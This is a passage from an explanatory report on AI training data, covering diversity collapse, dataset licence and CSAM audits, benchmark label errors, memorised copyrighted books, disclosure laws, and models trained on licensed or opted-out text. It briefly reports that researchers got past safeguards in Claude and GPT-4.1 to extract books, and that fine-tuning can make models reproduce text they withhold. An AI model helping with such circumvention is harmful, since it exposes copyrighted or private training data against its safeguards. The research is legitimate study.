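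*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores need a better comparison, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. Many people might also choose a river, but nobody collected human answers to the same questions.

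A model seems to lose most of its variety in post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base models with their finished versions, which share the same pretraining data, and found much less variety in the finished versions' stories. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss through each stage for three kinds of Olmo 3 model built on the same base model. The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning remained, averaged over 15 tasks.

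| Version | After fine-tuning on examples | After training on preferred answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | 93% |

The choice of post-training data seems to affect how varied a model's answers are. The Think version learned from reasoning examples written by only two AI models and lost most of its variety at once. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, and further fine-tuning on examples from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. A developer could therefore pretrain a model on very varied data and still end up with one that gives much the same answer every time.

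Some of the lost variety was undesirable because it consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, the finished models' stories were more alike than the base model's, but they beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

These experiments don't explain why models from different companies resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be shared data sources or training on other models' output, but they could not check, because developers keep the details private.

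Schaeffer and colleagues found that users can reliably recover some variety in a model's answers by changing the prompt. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use are not enough on their own, but the change they tested was switching off the Think model's reasoning, which made its answers less accurate and no more varied.

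## Audits of training datasets and the rules on disclosure

Outsiders can inspect a model's training data directly only if they have access to the dataset. Researchers with access have found faults that the datasets' makers missed, including wrong licences and illegal images. Most commercial developers do not release their data, so researchers have also looked for traces of it in finished models, and legislators have begun to require developers to publish descriptions of it.

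### Missing and mistaken licences

Several groups often build a dataset in stages. One copies text from websites, another adds questions and answers, and a third combines the result with dozens of other datasets and uploads the collection to a sharing site such as Hugging Face or GitHub. Each group may attach its own licence or none.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the provenance of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections, all used for fine-tuning. The sites that share these datasets gave no licence for more than 70% of them. Going back to the original papers and code cut that share to 30%. Where the sites did give a licence, it was wrong more than half the time. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences checked were in a different category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and the listed licence was often more permissive. A company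 could therefore believe it had permission for commercial use when the author had allowed only research.

Even a correct licence may not settle the matter, because the person who assembled a dataset may not own the text in it.

Gaps in the records also matter for safety, because they can hide whether the text came from a model that could pass on hidden traits. Respecting licences, however, could leave a company with less varied material for teaching its model how to behave in languages that have little training data. Mahari and colleagues found that the datasets closed to commercial use covered more of these languages, as well as more topics and more creative tasks.

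### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of more than 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, each with the text that accompanied it. The German nonprofit LAION built it from Common Crawl, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the LAION-5B dataset. The researchers checked the images without viewing them, using software that computed a fingerprint of each one and compared it with child protection organisations' fingerprints of known abuse images. The full report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), adds that classifiers and searches for similar pictures found new candidates, which outside organisations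 then verified.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) checked its links against more than 16 million fingerprints and removed 2,236, including 1,008 that the Stanford team had found to be live. Many of the other links were probably dead. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says this number refutes claims that there were many thousands. However, the figure covers only material its partners already knew about. The fingerprints also match only exact copies of a file, so a resized version of a known picture could have been missed.

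By Stanford's count, about one link in 5.8 million led to suspected abuse images. LAION had filtered the dataset before first releasing it, and concluded that filters alone cannot keep such material out of a collection this large. It recommends that developers also use the fingerprint lists.

A public list of the removed links would have helped people clean the copies they had already downloaded, but it would also have been a guide to abuse images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time. Anyone with an old copy can delete every entry that is not in the new version, without learning which few links were illegal.

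The audit established that the dataset contained links to abuse images, but not how much those images contributed to what image generators can produce. In the dose-response experiment described earlier, models trained without unsafe images still composed unsafe scenes from harmless parts. Removing abuse images is justified regardless of their effect on a model, because they are illegal and their circulation harms the children in them.

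An audit can also lead a company to withhold a model. According to Fortune (2023), Google decided in 2022 not to release its image generator Imagen after an audit of another LAION dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. OpenAI told reporters that it did not use LAION's data, but nobody outside the company could audit the data it did use.

### Wrong labels in standard tests

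The test sets developers use to judge their models also contain mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions. Five people reviewed each flagged example that the team checked, and about half of those labels were wrong.

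The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of doodles. The true rates may be higher because nobody reviewed the labels that the program did not flag. ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs included 2,916 with wrong labels, so a model that named every picture correctly would be marked wrong on about 6% of them.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models. On the mislabelled pictures, however, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the right labels less often. The larger models had probably learned the labellers' habitual mistakes from the training data. In a field with more label errors than ImageNet, a developer who chose the model with the highest score could end up with the one that best copied the labellers' mistakes.

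### How a nonsense phrase reached language models

Researchers have traced nearly the full history of one error. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. In November 2022, a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a published paper and reported it on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, then found more papers with the phrase and suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns (Retraction Watch, 2025). In that article, "vegetative" appears directly across from "electron microscopy", and software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

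*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) identifies two scanned papers from the 1950s with this fault, and a second, unrelated origin for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. Two Iranian papers used the wrong term in English in 2017 and 2019. The publisher MDPI later corrected "vegetative" to "scanning" in another paper, which fits a translation error.

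Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had picked up the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense term, as did the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers compared what is publicly known about each model's training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. It supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens, according to Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*.

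This is a reasonable inference but not a direct observation. GPT-3 was also about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so the older model might have failed to learn such a rare phrase even if its corpus had contained it. With a fully open corpus, a researcher could check by searching for the phrase.

The evidence is weakest for the last link, from models back into published papers. By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers, and it had become more frequent in the 2020s, when authors began to write with AI. But an author could also have mistranslated the term or copied it from an earlier paper. Magazinov suspected that a network was producing fake papers and that a machine-written phrase was passing from one paper to the next.

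The error is hard to remove because Common Crawl is too large for most researchers to search, and developers do not publish precise details of what they took from it. A filter that deleted every page with the phrase would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, notes that post-training reduces some errors that models copy from their data, such as common misconceptions, but someone has to know about an error to correct it. The Problematic Paper Screener has the same limit, because it searches 130 million articles each week only for phrases already on its list.

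Publishers did not reliably catch the mistake either. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about a 2024 paper on bacterial cellulose made from date syrup, the company said the journal's editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier has since issued a correction. These papers had human authors, at least in name, and appeared in reputable journals, so a developer who licensed the journals would still have received the error.

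### Books stored in finished models

A model's output may reveal part of its training dataset even when the developer keeps that dataset secret. Models memorise some of their training data, storing the text in some form in their weights. If a model reproduces a long passage almost word for word, chance is not a plausible explanation.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

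p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A model that gave each correct token in a 50-token passage a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9⁵⁰ is roughly 0.005. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the model's probability of reproducing it was at least one in a thousand, and they repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book.

They checked the method on text that the models could not have memorised, using books published after the models were trained and a model not trained on whole copyrighted books. Only famous quotations and standard wording such as copyright notices passed the threshold. In one of the new books, no other passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion.

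Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model trained on Books3, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages across the collection, but it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. With a stricter threshold of one in a hundred, the researchers could recover 91% of the Harry Potter book, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta.

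Both novels were in the training data, so failing to extract a book does not show that it was absent. If a book can be extracted, it was almost certainly included, in whole or in pieces. The same would be true of a false medical claim or a set of dangerous instructions. A document can also influence a model that cannot recite it.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed that books could also be extracted from deployed products in August and September 2025. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures cannot be used to rank them. The researchers had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 but not in the other two. Across eleven copyrighted books, most attempts recovered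 10% or less.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) later reported higher figures, with three fine-tuned models reproducing up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this measure counts any five-word match, while researchers in the field usually require about 37 words. Liu and colleagues also pooled 100 outputs for every excerpt, which produced about 100 times as much text as the book contained, and their prompts included detailed plot summaries that may have revealed some of the wording. Cooper, who co-wrote the two earlier studies, published the critique after people planning lawsuits asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

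Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports much of this criticism. In their main experiment, matches of five to nine words accounted for 77% of the text they counted as recovered, and matches of 50 words or more for under 6%. They also report two checks against unrelated books, and the rate of chance matches in both was well below their results. Cooper says, however, that the paper lacks the controls needed to judge how inflated those results are. Neither side disputes the longest passages, some of which are hundreds of words long. Matches of 50 words or more covered 69% of one short novel, *Coraline*.

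The long passages also suggest where the training text came from. Liu and colleagues searched for them in two collections of web text totalling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words were missing from both, but 80 of the 81 books were in at least one of two pirate libraries, Books3 and LibGen. The models had therefore probably learned from complete copies rather than from excerpts on websites. A model's output cannot establish whether those copies were pirated or bought. Anthropic, for example, bought and scanned millions of printed books.

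The more important finding for safety is that a model may retain text it refuses to recite. Cooper agrees with Liu and colleagues that fine-tuning can make a chatbot reproduce memorised material it normally withholds, and cites an earlier experiment that recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT. A model could reveal private information from its training data in the same way.

### Traces in the weights

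With an open-weight model, a researcher can look for signs of the training data without prompting the model. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary*, examined the last layer of three models, which scores every token in the vocabulary before the model picks one. Singular value decomposition splits this layer's table of weights into separate patterns, ordered by strength, that each favour certain tokens. Miyashita read the top 20 tokens in each of the 30 strongest patterns.

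In Google's Gemma 2, the most tightly grouped pattern consisted of English words in spellings from before the nineteenth century, with the long "s", which suggests that the corpus contained many digitised old books. In a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, several patterns contained words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print, and post-training had not removed them.

The method is quick and cheap, but Miyashita did not compare its results with the real corpora. The list of tokens complicates the results, because developers draw it up before training and sometimes from different text. OpenAI's open-weight model, for instance, has tokens for Chinese lottery spam that probably appeared very little in its training data. Offensive words in the weights also do not establish that a model will use them. A model has to learn slurs to recognise them, as the experiment with 4chan posts suggested.

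### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed rules on data quality, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The data used to train and test these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. Developers must document where the data came from and look for gaps and for biases that could affect people's health, safety or rights. The detailed records are for regulators and assessors, not the public.

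Most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

General-purpose models, including the large chatbots, come under a different rule. Since August 2025 their developers have had to publish a summary of the content used for training, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. In the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets, the names of their web crawlers and the web domains that supplied the most text, and state whether they used licensed material, user data or generated data. They do not have to list individual works.

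Developers can report dataset size in very broad ranges on the EU's template for training data summaries. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, which is the top range. Developers must describe how they removed illegal content, but only in general terms. Fuller information about filtering, unsuitable sources and bias goes into technical documents that the EU's AI Office can request in confidence.

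Since 1 January 2026, California's A.B. 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of examples and when the data was collected. They must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data, and whether they cleaned or modified it. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

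### The dispute over listing copyrighted works

A.B. 412, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed requiring developers to document the copyrighted works they had trained on and to tell copyright owners, on request, whether their works were among them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that nobody could compile such a list. In the United States, copyright applies automatically to almost anything a person writes or draws, and a web page often does not name the copyright owner. No database holds copies of all registered works that a developer could compare with its corpus. The group also argues that the requirement would burden small developers most. The bill's supporters reply that creators cannot enforce their rights or negotiate payment without knowing whether a developer used their work.

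The audits give each side some support. Mahari and colleagues, working with legal experts, could not find a licence for 30% of their datasets, and identifying the owner of every page in a web crawl would be far harder. But LAION compared billions of links with millions of fingerprints, and a study of Chinese state media searched a large corpus for matching five-word sequences. A developer could use similar methods to answer an owner who supplies a copy of a book. Answering such requests is therefore much more practical than compiling a full list in advance, though a search could miss altered copies and confuse a few quoted passages with a whole book.

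### Whether a copyright disclosure would reveal a safety problem

A list of sources is most useful for safety after someone has found a fault in one of them. Once the Stanford team had reported illegal images in LAION-5B, anyone who knew that a model was trained on that dataset could ask what the developer had done about them. The EU's list of web domains could also help researchers check whether state-controlled news sites were among a model's larger sources.

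Such a list would reveal much less about a fault that nobody had yet discovered. The entry "Common Crawl" would be accurate whether or not the corpus contained 250 poisoned pages. The names of the journals in a corpus would not have exposed "vegetative electron microscopy", and a list of copyright owners would not show whether the developer had removed papers on dangerous biology or how much of the text was in Hausa.

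To judge those things, an auditor would need to know what the developer filtered out, how well the filters worked and how much text was in each language. Ideally, the auditor could also search the corpus. None of this requires the names of copyright owners. Some of it may be unsafe to publish, as with LAION's removed links, which is a reason to give vetted auditors access instead of relying on public summaries.

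Copyright disputes can also make audits harder. Mahari and colleagues say that developers stopped describing their data partly because they feared copyright claims, and Snoswell and colleagues report that takedown requests have obstructed attempts to reconstruct secret datasets. If legislators strengthen creators' rights without also requiring developers to give auditors access, developers will have more reason to hide the data that safety researchers need.

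## Models trained without copyrighted or restricted works

To measure how much a book in the training data improved a model, researchers have to compare the model with one trained without the book. Several teams have made such comparisons, though they left out different things. Some used only text that is out of copyright or that its owner lets anyone use. Others used ordinary web pages, most of which are under copyright, but left out sites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away. Owners usually make this request in a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may visit and the pages they may copy, but crawlers can ignore it.

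### Open text only

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe an eight-terabyte collection of text from 30 sources, including research papers, software, government documents, old books and video transcripts. They accepted only public domain text and licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, which ruled out licences that forbid commercial use. They also rejected collections where someone other than the copyright owner might have attached the licence. They avoided text generated by AI models because it is legally unclear whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

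After filtering, 1.8 terabytes remained. The team repeated many of the sources, most of them up to six times, to make a training mix of about one trillion tokens. One collection of research papers supplied 27% of the mix, and news supplied 0.04%.

To compare this mix with other corpora, the researchers trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each and averaged each model's scores on tests of knowledge and common sense.

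| Corpus | Contents | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | Open text in many languages | 37.6 |
| The Pile | Varied sources, including unlicensed text | 39.6 |
| Common Pile mix | Open text, mostly English | 40.8 |
| OSCAR | Lightly filtered web pages | 40.9 |
| FineWeb | Carefully filtered web pages | 43.7 |

The model trained on the Common Pile mix matched or slightly beat the FineWeb model on school science and academic knowledge. It did much worse on everyday common sense, scoring 39.9 against FineWeb's 48.2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport, which are scarce in the Common Pile. The gap with FineWeb therefore seems to come from a lack of amateur writing, which makes it weak evidence for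 the value of professional work.

Common Corpus, at 7.4 terabytes, is almost as large as the Common Pile. *Common Corpus* (2025) lists a French state start-up, Mozilla and Wikimedia among the organisations that helped to build it. The corpus covers more languages than the Common Pile and so contains much less English, which put it at a disadvantage in these English tests. The Common Pile mix had also been heavily filtered and rebalanced. Even so, the gap between the two open corpora (3.2 points) was larger than the gap between the Common Pile mix and FineWeb (2.9 points). Whether a corpus is openly licensed is therefore a poor predictor of how good a model trained on it will be.

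Kandpal and colleagues also trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, averaged 54.7 on 11 tests, compared with 53.4 for Meta's original LLaMA, a model of the same size trained on about as much text. The second, trained on two trillion tokens, averaged 57.4 against 55.8 for Llama 2.

The first Comma model's lead comes from two coding tests. On the other nine tests, it averages 58.9 and LLaMA averages 59.9. The comparison models also date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since learned to filter web text better, so the comparison with FineWeb is the harder test.

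The amount of open text may be a bigger obstacle than its quality. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the same tests. The Common Pile is far too small for a training run of that length, since training the Comma model on two trillion tokens already required repeating some sources up to 16 times. The supply is growing, however, and about half of the Common Pile's text from sources with reliable dates has appeared since 2020.

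The team removed toxic text from many of the sources but did not test whether the Comma models were less likely to write abuse or help with a crime.

### Leaving out sites that opted out

Apertus is a pair of open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report training them on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Most of this was web text, so the models learned from copyrighted pages, but only those whose owners had not objected.

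Most developers who respect robots.txt check it when they copy a page. The Apertus team also applied later opt-outs to pages copied earlier. They checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the two million sites that supplied the most text, half of them in English. If a site's file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted everything collected from that site since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. The team kept pages from sites with no readable file.

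To discourage memorisation, the team also used a method called Goldfish loss, which skips about 2% of the tokens when measuring the model's error, so the model is never trained to predict every token of a long passage. The model did not learn to reproduce passages word for word, even those that appeared 128 times in the training data.

The table compares the models with others of similar size. The first two columns give the base models' average scores, and the third gives the post-trained models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

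| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 | 56.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| Llama 70B (3.1, then 3.3 for TruthfulQA) | 67.3 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 69.7 |

The small Apertus model performs about as well as comparable models, but the large one scores well below its peers on factual knowledge. Leaving out pages might lower a large model's scores more, because it has the capacity to remember more of what they contain. But the models also differ in design, languages, training time and post-training, so the cause can't be determined from the table.

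Hernández-Cano and colleagues also ran safety tests, and warn that the models may still produce toxic text and behave unsafely in other ways. These tests cannot show how the opt-outs affected safety, because neither model has an otherwise identical version trained with the opted-out pages included. The team also removed the most toxic 5% of documents in nine languages and trained the models to follow a charter of Swiss values, and both steps could have affected the results.

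In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) compared small models trained with and without data from websites that block AI crawlers. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which eliminated 8% of the tokens. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another on the filtered version, using 100 billion tokens for each. For a third model, they also removed the pages of 1,158 news publishers, which eliminated about another 4%.

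Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5, the one trained without opted-out sites 42.8, and the one trained without news 42.6. The second model's small lead comes from one test, Winogrande, without which the model trained on everything would be 0.3 points ahead of it. Differences of this size are probably due to chance, and the opt-outs seem to have made almost no difference to general ability.

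Blocking a crawler doesn't remove the copies of an article on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched a training collection for 50-token sequences from the *New York Times*, before and after removing sites that had opted out of crawling. They found matches in 0.354% of documents in the full collection and 0.267% after the removal. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles. The model trained without the opted-out sites reproduced less of the newspaper's text than the model trained on the full collection, and answered slightly fewer questions about the articles correctly (27.5% against 28.9%).

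Some other losses were clearer. The model trained without opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to fool language models. The researchers suggest that training on newspapers helps a model resist such claims.

Medicine showed the most consistent gap. In a longer run of 1.7 trillion tokens, Fan and colleagues added the opted-out medical pages back for the last 100 billion tokens. The score on questions drawn from biomedical papers rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on public health and science claims rose from 44.5 to 46.9. Restoring news the same way did not improve answers to questions based on Reuters articles. The medical result is the most relevant to safety because a wrong medical answer can hurt someone, although these tests measured only whether the model knew the answer.

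### Books and newspapers in Norwegian

In late 2023, Norwegian publishers' organisations asked the government for compensation if developers used their works to train AI. The culture ministry asked the National Library to measure what those works were worth. The library and two universities set up the Mímir project with the rightsholders' consent. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

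The researchers trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters. The "base" corpus had 40 billion words of web pages, public documents, code and older books and newspapers. The "extended" corpus had 82 billion words, including 18 billion from protected books and 9 billion from protected newspapers. They tested the models on 28 tasks, grouped the tasks into nine skills, and scored each skill out of 100.

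The model trained on the extended corpus scored 6.7% higher in total than the one trained on the base corpus. But only about two thirds of the added words came from protected works. The rest were web text and code that the researchers added to keep the balance between languages. Both models also trained for the same number of steps, so the base model went through its smaller corpus three times while the other went through its larger one twice.

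To compare genres, the team further trained the finished base model on different sets of protected works. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Total (out of 900) | Norwegian language | World knowledge | Fairness and truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 414.0 | 38.3 | 41.1 | 53.5 |
| Extended | 441.8 | 47.6 | 43.4 | 51.0 |
| Base, then newspapers | 440.4 | 58.2 | 41.6 | 48.0 |
| Base, then nonfiction books | 427.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 56.5 |
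| Base, then fiction books | 408.2 | 41.2 | 39.7 | 48.0 |

Newspapers raised the total score by 6.4%, almost as much as the whole extended corpus did. Nearly all of the gain came from better Norwegian and better translation, and world knowledge hardly changed. Fiction lowered the total score by 1.4%, though it made the model's writing more varied. Books translated into Norwegian lowered it by 1.1%. De la Rosa and colleagues note that their tests did not cover creative writing or understanding of plots, where one might expect novels to help most.

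These genre models all had 16% more training than the base model, and the team did not train the base model for the same extra time on its own corpus. Comparisons among the genre models are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the base model.

The advantage of training on protected works almost disappeared when the researchers started with Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of training a model from scratch. Training Mistral on the extended corpus gave results only 0.6% better than training it on the base corpus. Mistral may have had less to gain because it had already learned from a great deal of text, or its undisclosed training data may already have included similar works. Fine-tuning on about 5,000 example instructions also narrowed the gap between the models trained from scratch, from 6.7% to 2.9%.

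The project's closest measure of safety was its fairness and truthfulness score, which combines a test of bias against groups of people with a Norwegian version of TruthfulQA. The extended corpus lowered the score from 53.5 to 51.0 for models trained from scratch, but raised it from 51.3 to 54.6 for models that started from Mistral. When the team ranked the models task by task instead of adding up their scores, both results reversed.

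The project's effects are too inconsistent to be good evidence that protected works made the models either fairer or less truthful. The difference between nonfiction (56.5) and fiction or newspapers (48.0 each) is larger, but it is based on one training run per genre.

### Pirated books in commercial models

Commercial developers do not publish models trained with and without a given set of books, so Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, looked for a natural experiment. They tested models on 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, the pirated collection that also featured in the research on memorised books.

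For each book, they took up to 100 short passages that each contained a single name. They hid the name and asked the model to supply it, without telling it which book the passage came from. People score about zero on this kind of test because the passage rarely reveals the name.

Simply comparing books inside and outside the collection would be misleading. A famous novel is more likely to be in a pirate library, but it is also more likely to appear in reviews, summaries and quotations across the web. A model could answer questions about it accurately without having been trained on the full text.

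Jia and Nagaraj used the year of publication to separate the effect of access to a book from the effect of its fame. Books3 has many books from 2011 to 2014 and few from after 2018, probably because of when the pirate library behind it was most active. A book from 2018 was therefore much more likely to be in Books3 than one from 2022, for reasons that have little to do with how famous either book is.

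Suppose the collection includes 70% of the books from one group of years and 30% from another, and a model is one percentage point more accurate on the first group. If the years differ in no other relevant way, the 40-point gap in inclusion must account for the whole difference, so including a book raises accuracy on it by 1/0.4, or 2.5 percentage points. Economists call the publication year an instrumental variable. The researchers did the equivalent calculation across all years and checked that the results held when they adjusted for each book's reviews and ratings.

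| Model | Average accuracy | Gain from inclusion in Books3 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 15% | 1.3 points | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 point | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 points | 7% |
| Llama 8B | 4% | 0.1 points | None detectable |

The gain was larger for little-known books, which fits the idea that a model can learn about famous ones elsewhere. For books with more than 1,000 reviews, inclusion appeared to lower accuracy, which the researchers call puzzling. Having the full text seems unlikely to hurt, so the year of publication may reflect something besides access. For example, other pirate libraries may have similar gaps in the same years, and the newest books may have come out too late for some models to learn about them from any source.

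In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag accepts that Books3 left a measurable trace but objects to calling the result "performance". In the test, a model fills in a hidden word, which is very close to its pretraining task, and other researchers had used the same test to detect memorisation. Sag argues that the score is little evidence of how well a model summarises, reasons or behaves safely. Jia and Nagaraj also describe the test as narrow.

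The objection is right about general ability, but memory matters for rare facts. A minor character's name is arbitrary, so a model cannot work it out. The larger gain for obscure books is consistent with the theorems about facts that appear only once. A specialist history book might supply more useful rare facts, but this study did not test that.

### Which sites are closing to crawlers

The supply of web text is shrinking as more sites opt out. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that in less than a year, robots.txt files had newly restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web corpus, and other major corpora. That figure counts only requests that a crawler can read automatically. The sites' terms of service restricted nearly 45%.

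By January 2025, the opt-outs covered 8% of the tokens in the collection that Fan and colleagues used. The 8% figure is not a precise measure of growth, because the corpora differ. The Apertus figures suggest that opting out was about twice as common, by volume of text, among English-language sites as among others.

The 20 sites that lost the most documents in Fan and colleagues' collection were mostly news, science and technology, and health sites. Some of them had blocked a crawler from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as early as 2021. They began blocking OpenAI's crawler in mid-2023 and several other large companies' crawlers by mid-2024. *Consent in Crisis* reports a similar shift away from news and forums, and warns that the remaining text will be older and less representative. In the study of state media described earlier, independent outlets opted out far more often than government-controlled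 ones.

Image datasets raise a further problem because they are often lists of links, and each user downloads the images separately. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a dataset whose links come from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt files, yet 353,000 of the files now name it. The researchers suspect that many owners added the restriction after Common Crawl had already archived their pages. Someone who downloads the images today under a different crawler name may never notice the restriction.

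A publisher that opts out by blocking crawlers can still sell licences to AI developers, but a small developer or a university may be unable to pay. The experiments so far show that losing 8% of web text does little harm to models' general ability, but they cannot show what would happen if the sites that republish news and medical information blocked crawlers too.

### The missing safety experiment

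Five of these projects trained or tested models. Only the Apertus team ran tests designed to measure safety, and they had no matching model for comparison. The Norwegian team measured bias and truthfulness in one combined score. The Common Pile, opt-out and pirated-book studies measured only knowledge, skill or memory. Therefore, none of the five shows whether using licensed work makes a model less likely to cause harm.

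Testing that would require two matched corpora, one licensed and one unlicensed. The texts would have to differ, since a licence does not change the data. The licensed corpus would contain material a developer could get by paying, and the unlicensed corpus would contain what the developer would otherwise use.

Researchers could start with three copies of the same open text. They would add licensed books and journalism to the first, the same amount of freely crawled web text to the second, and the same amount of generated text to the third. They would match the additions as closely as possible in language, subject and date. If the licensed text was also better edited, they would need another corpus with well-edited unlicensed text to separate the effect of editing from that of licensing. They would need to train on each corpus several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

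All the models would then receive the same post-training. The researchers would test them before and after post-training, and again after some harmless fine-tuning, since that can weaken safety training. They would have to test for dangerous knowledge, compliance with harmful requests, bias and false medical claims separately, because the same corpus could reduce one problem and worsen another.

A first step would be to test the Norwegian project's finished models on a few thousand harmful requests, which would take a tiny fraction of the 270,000 hours of processor time used to train them. The team does not release the models trained on protected works, so it would have to run the tests itself or give outside researchers access.

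## The argument that protecting creators makes AI safer

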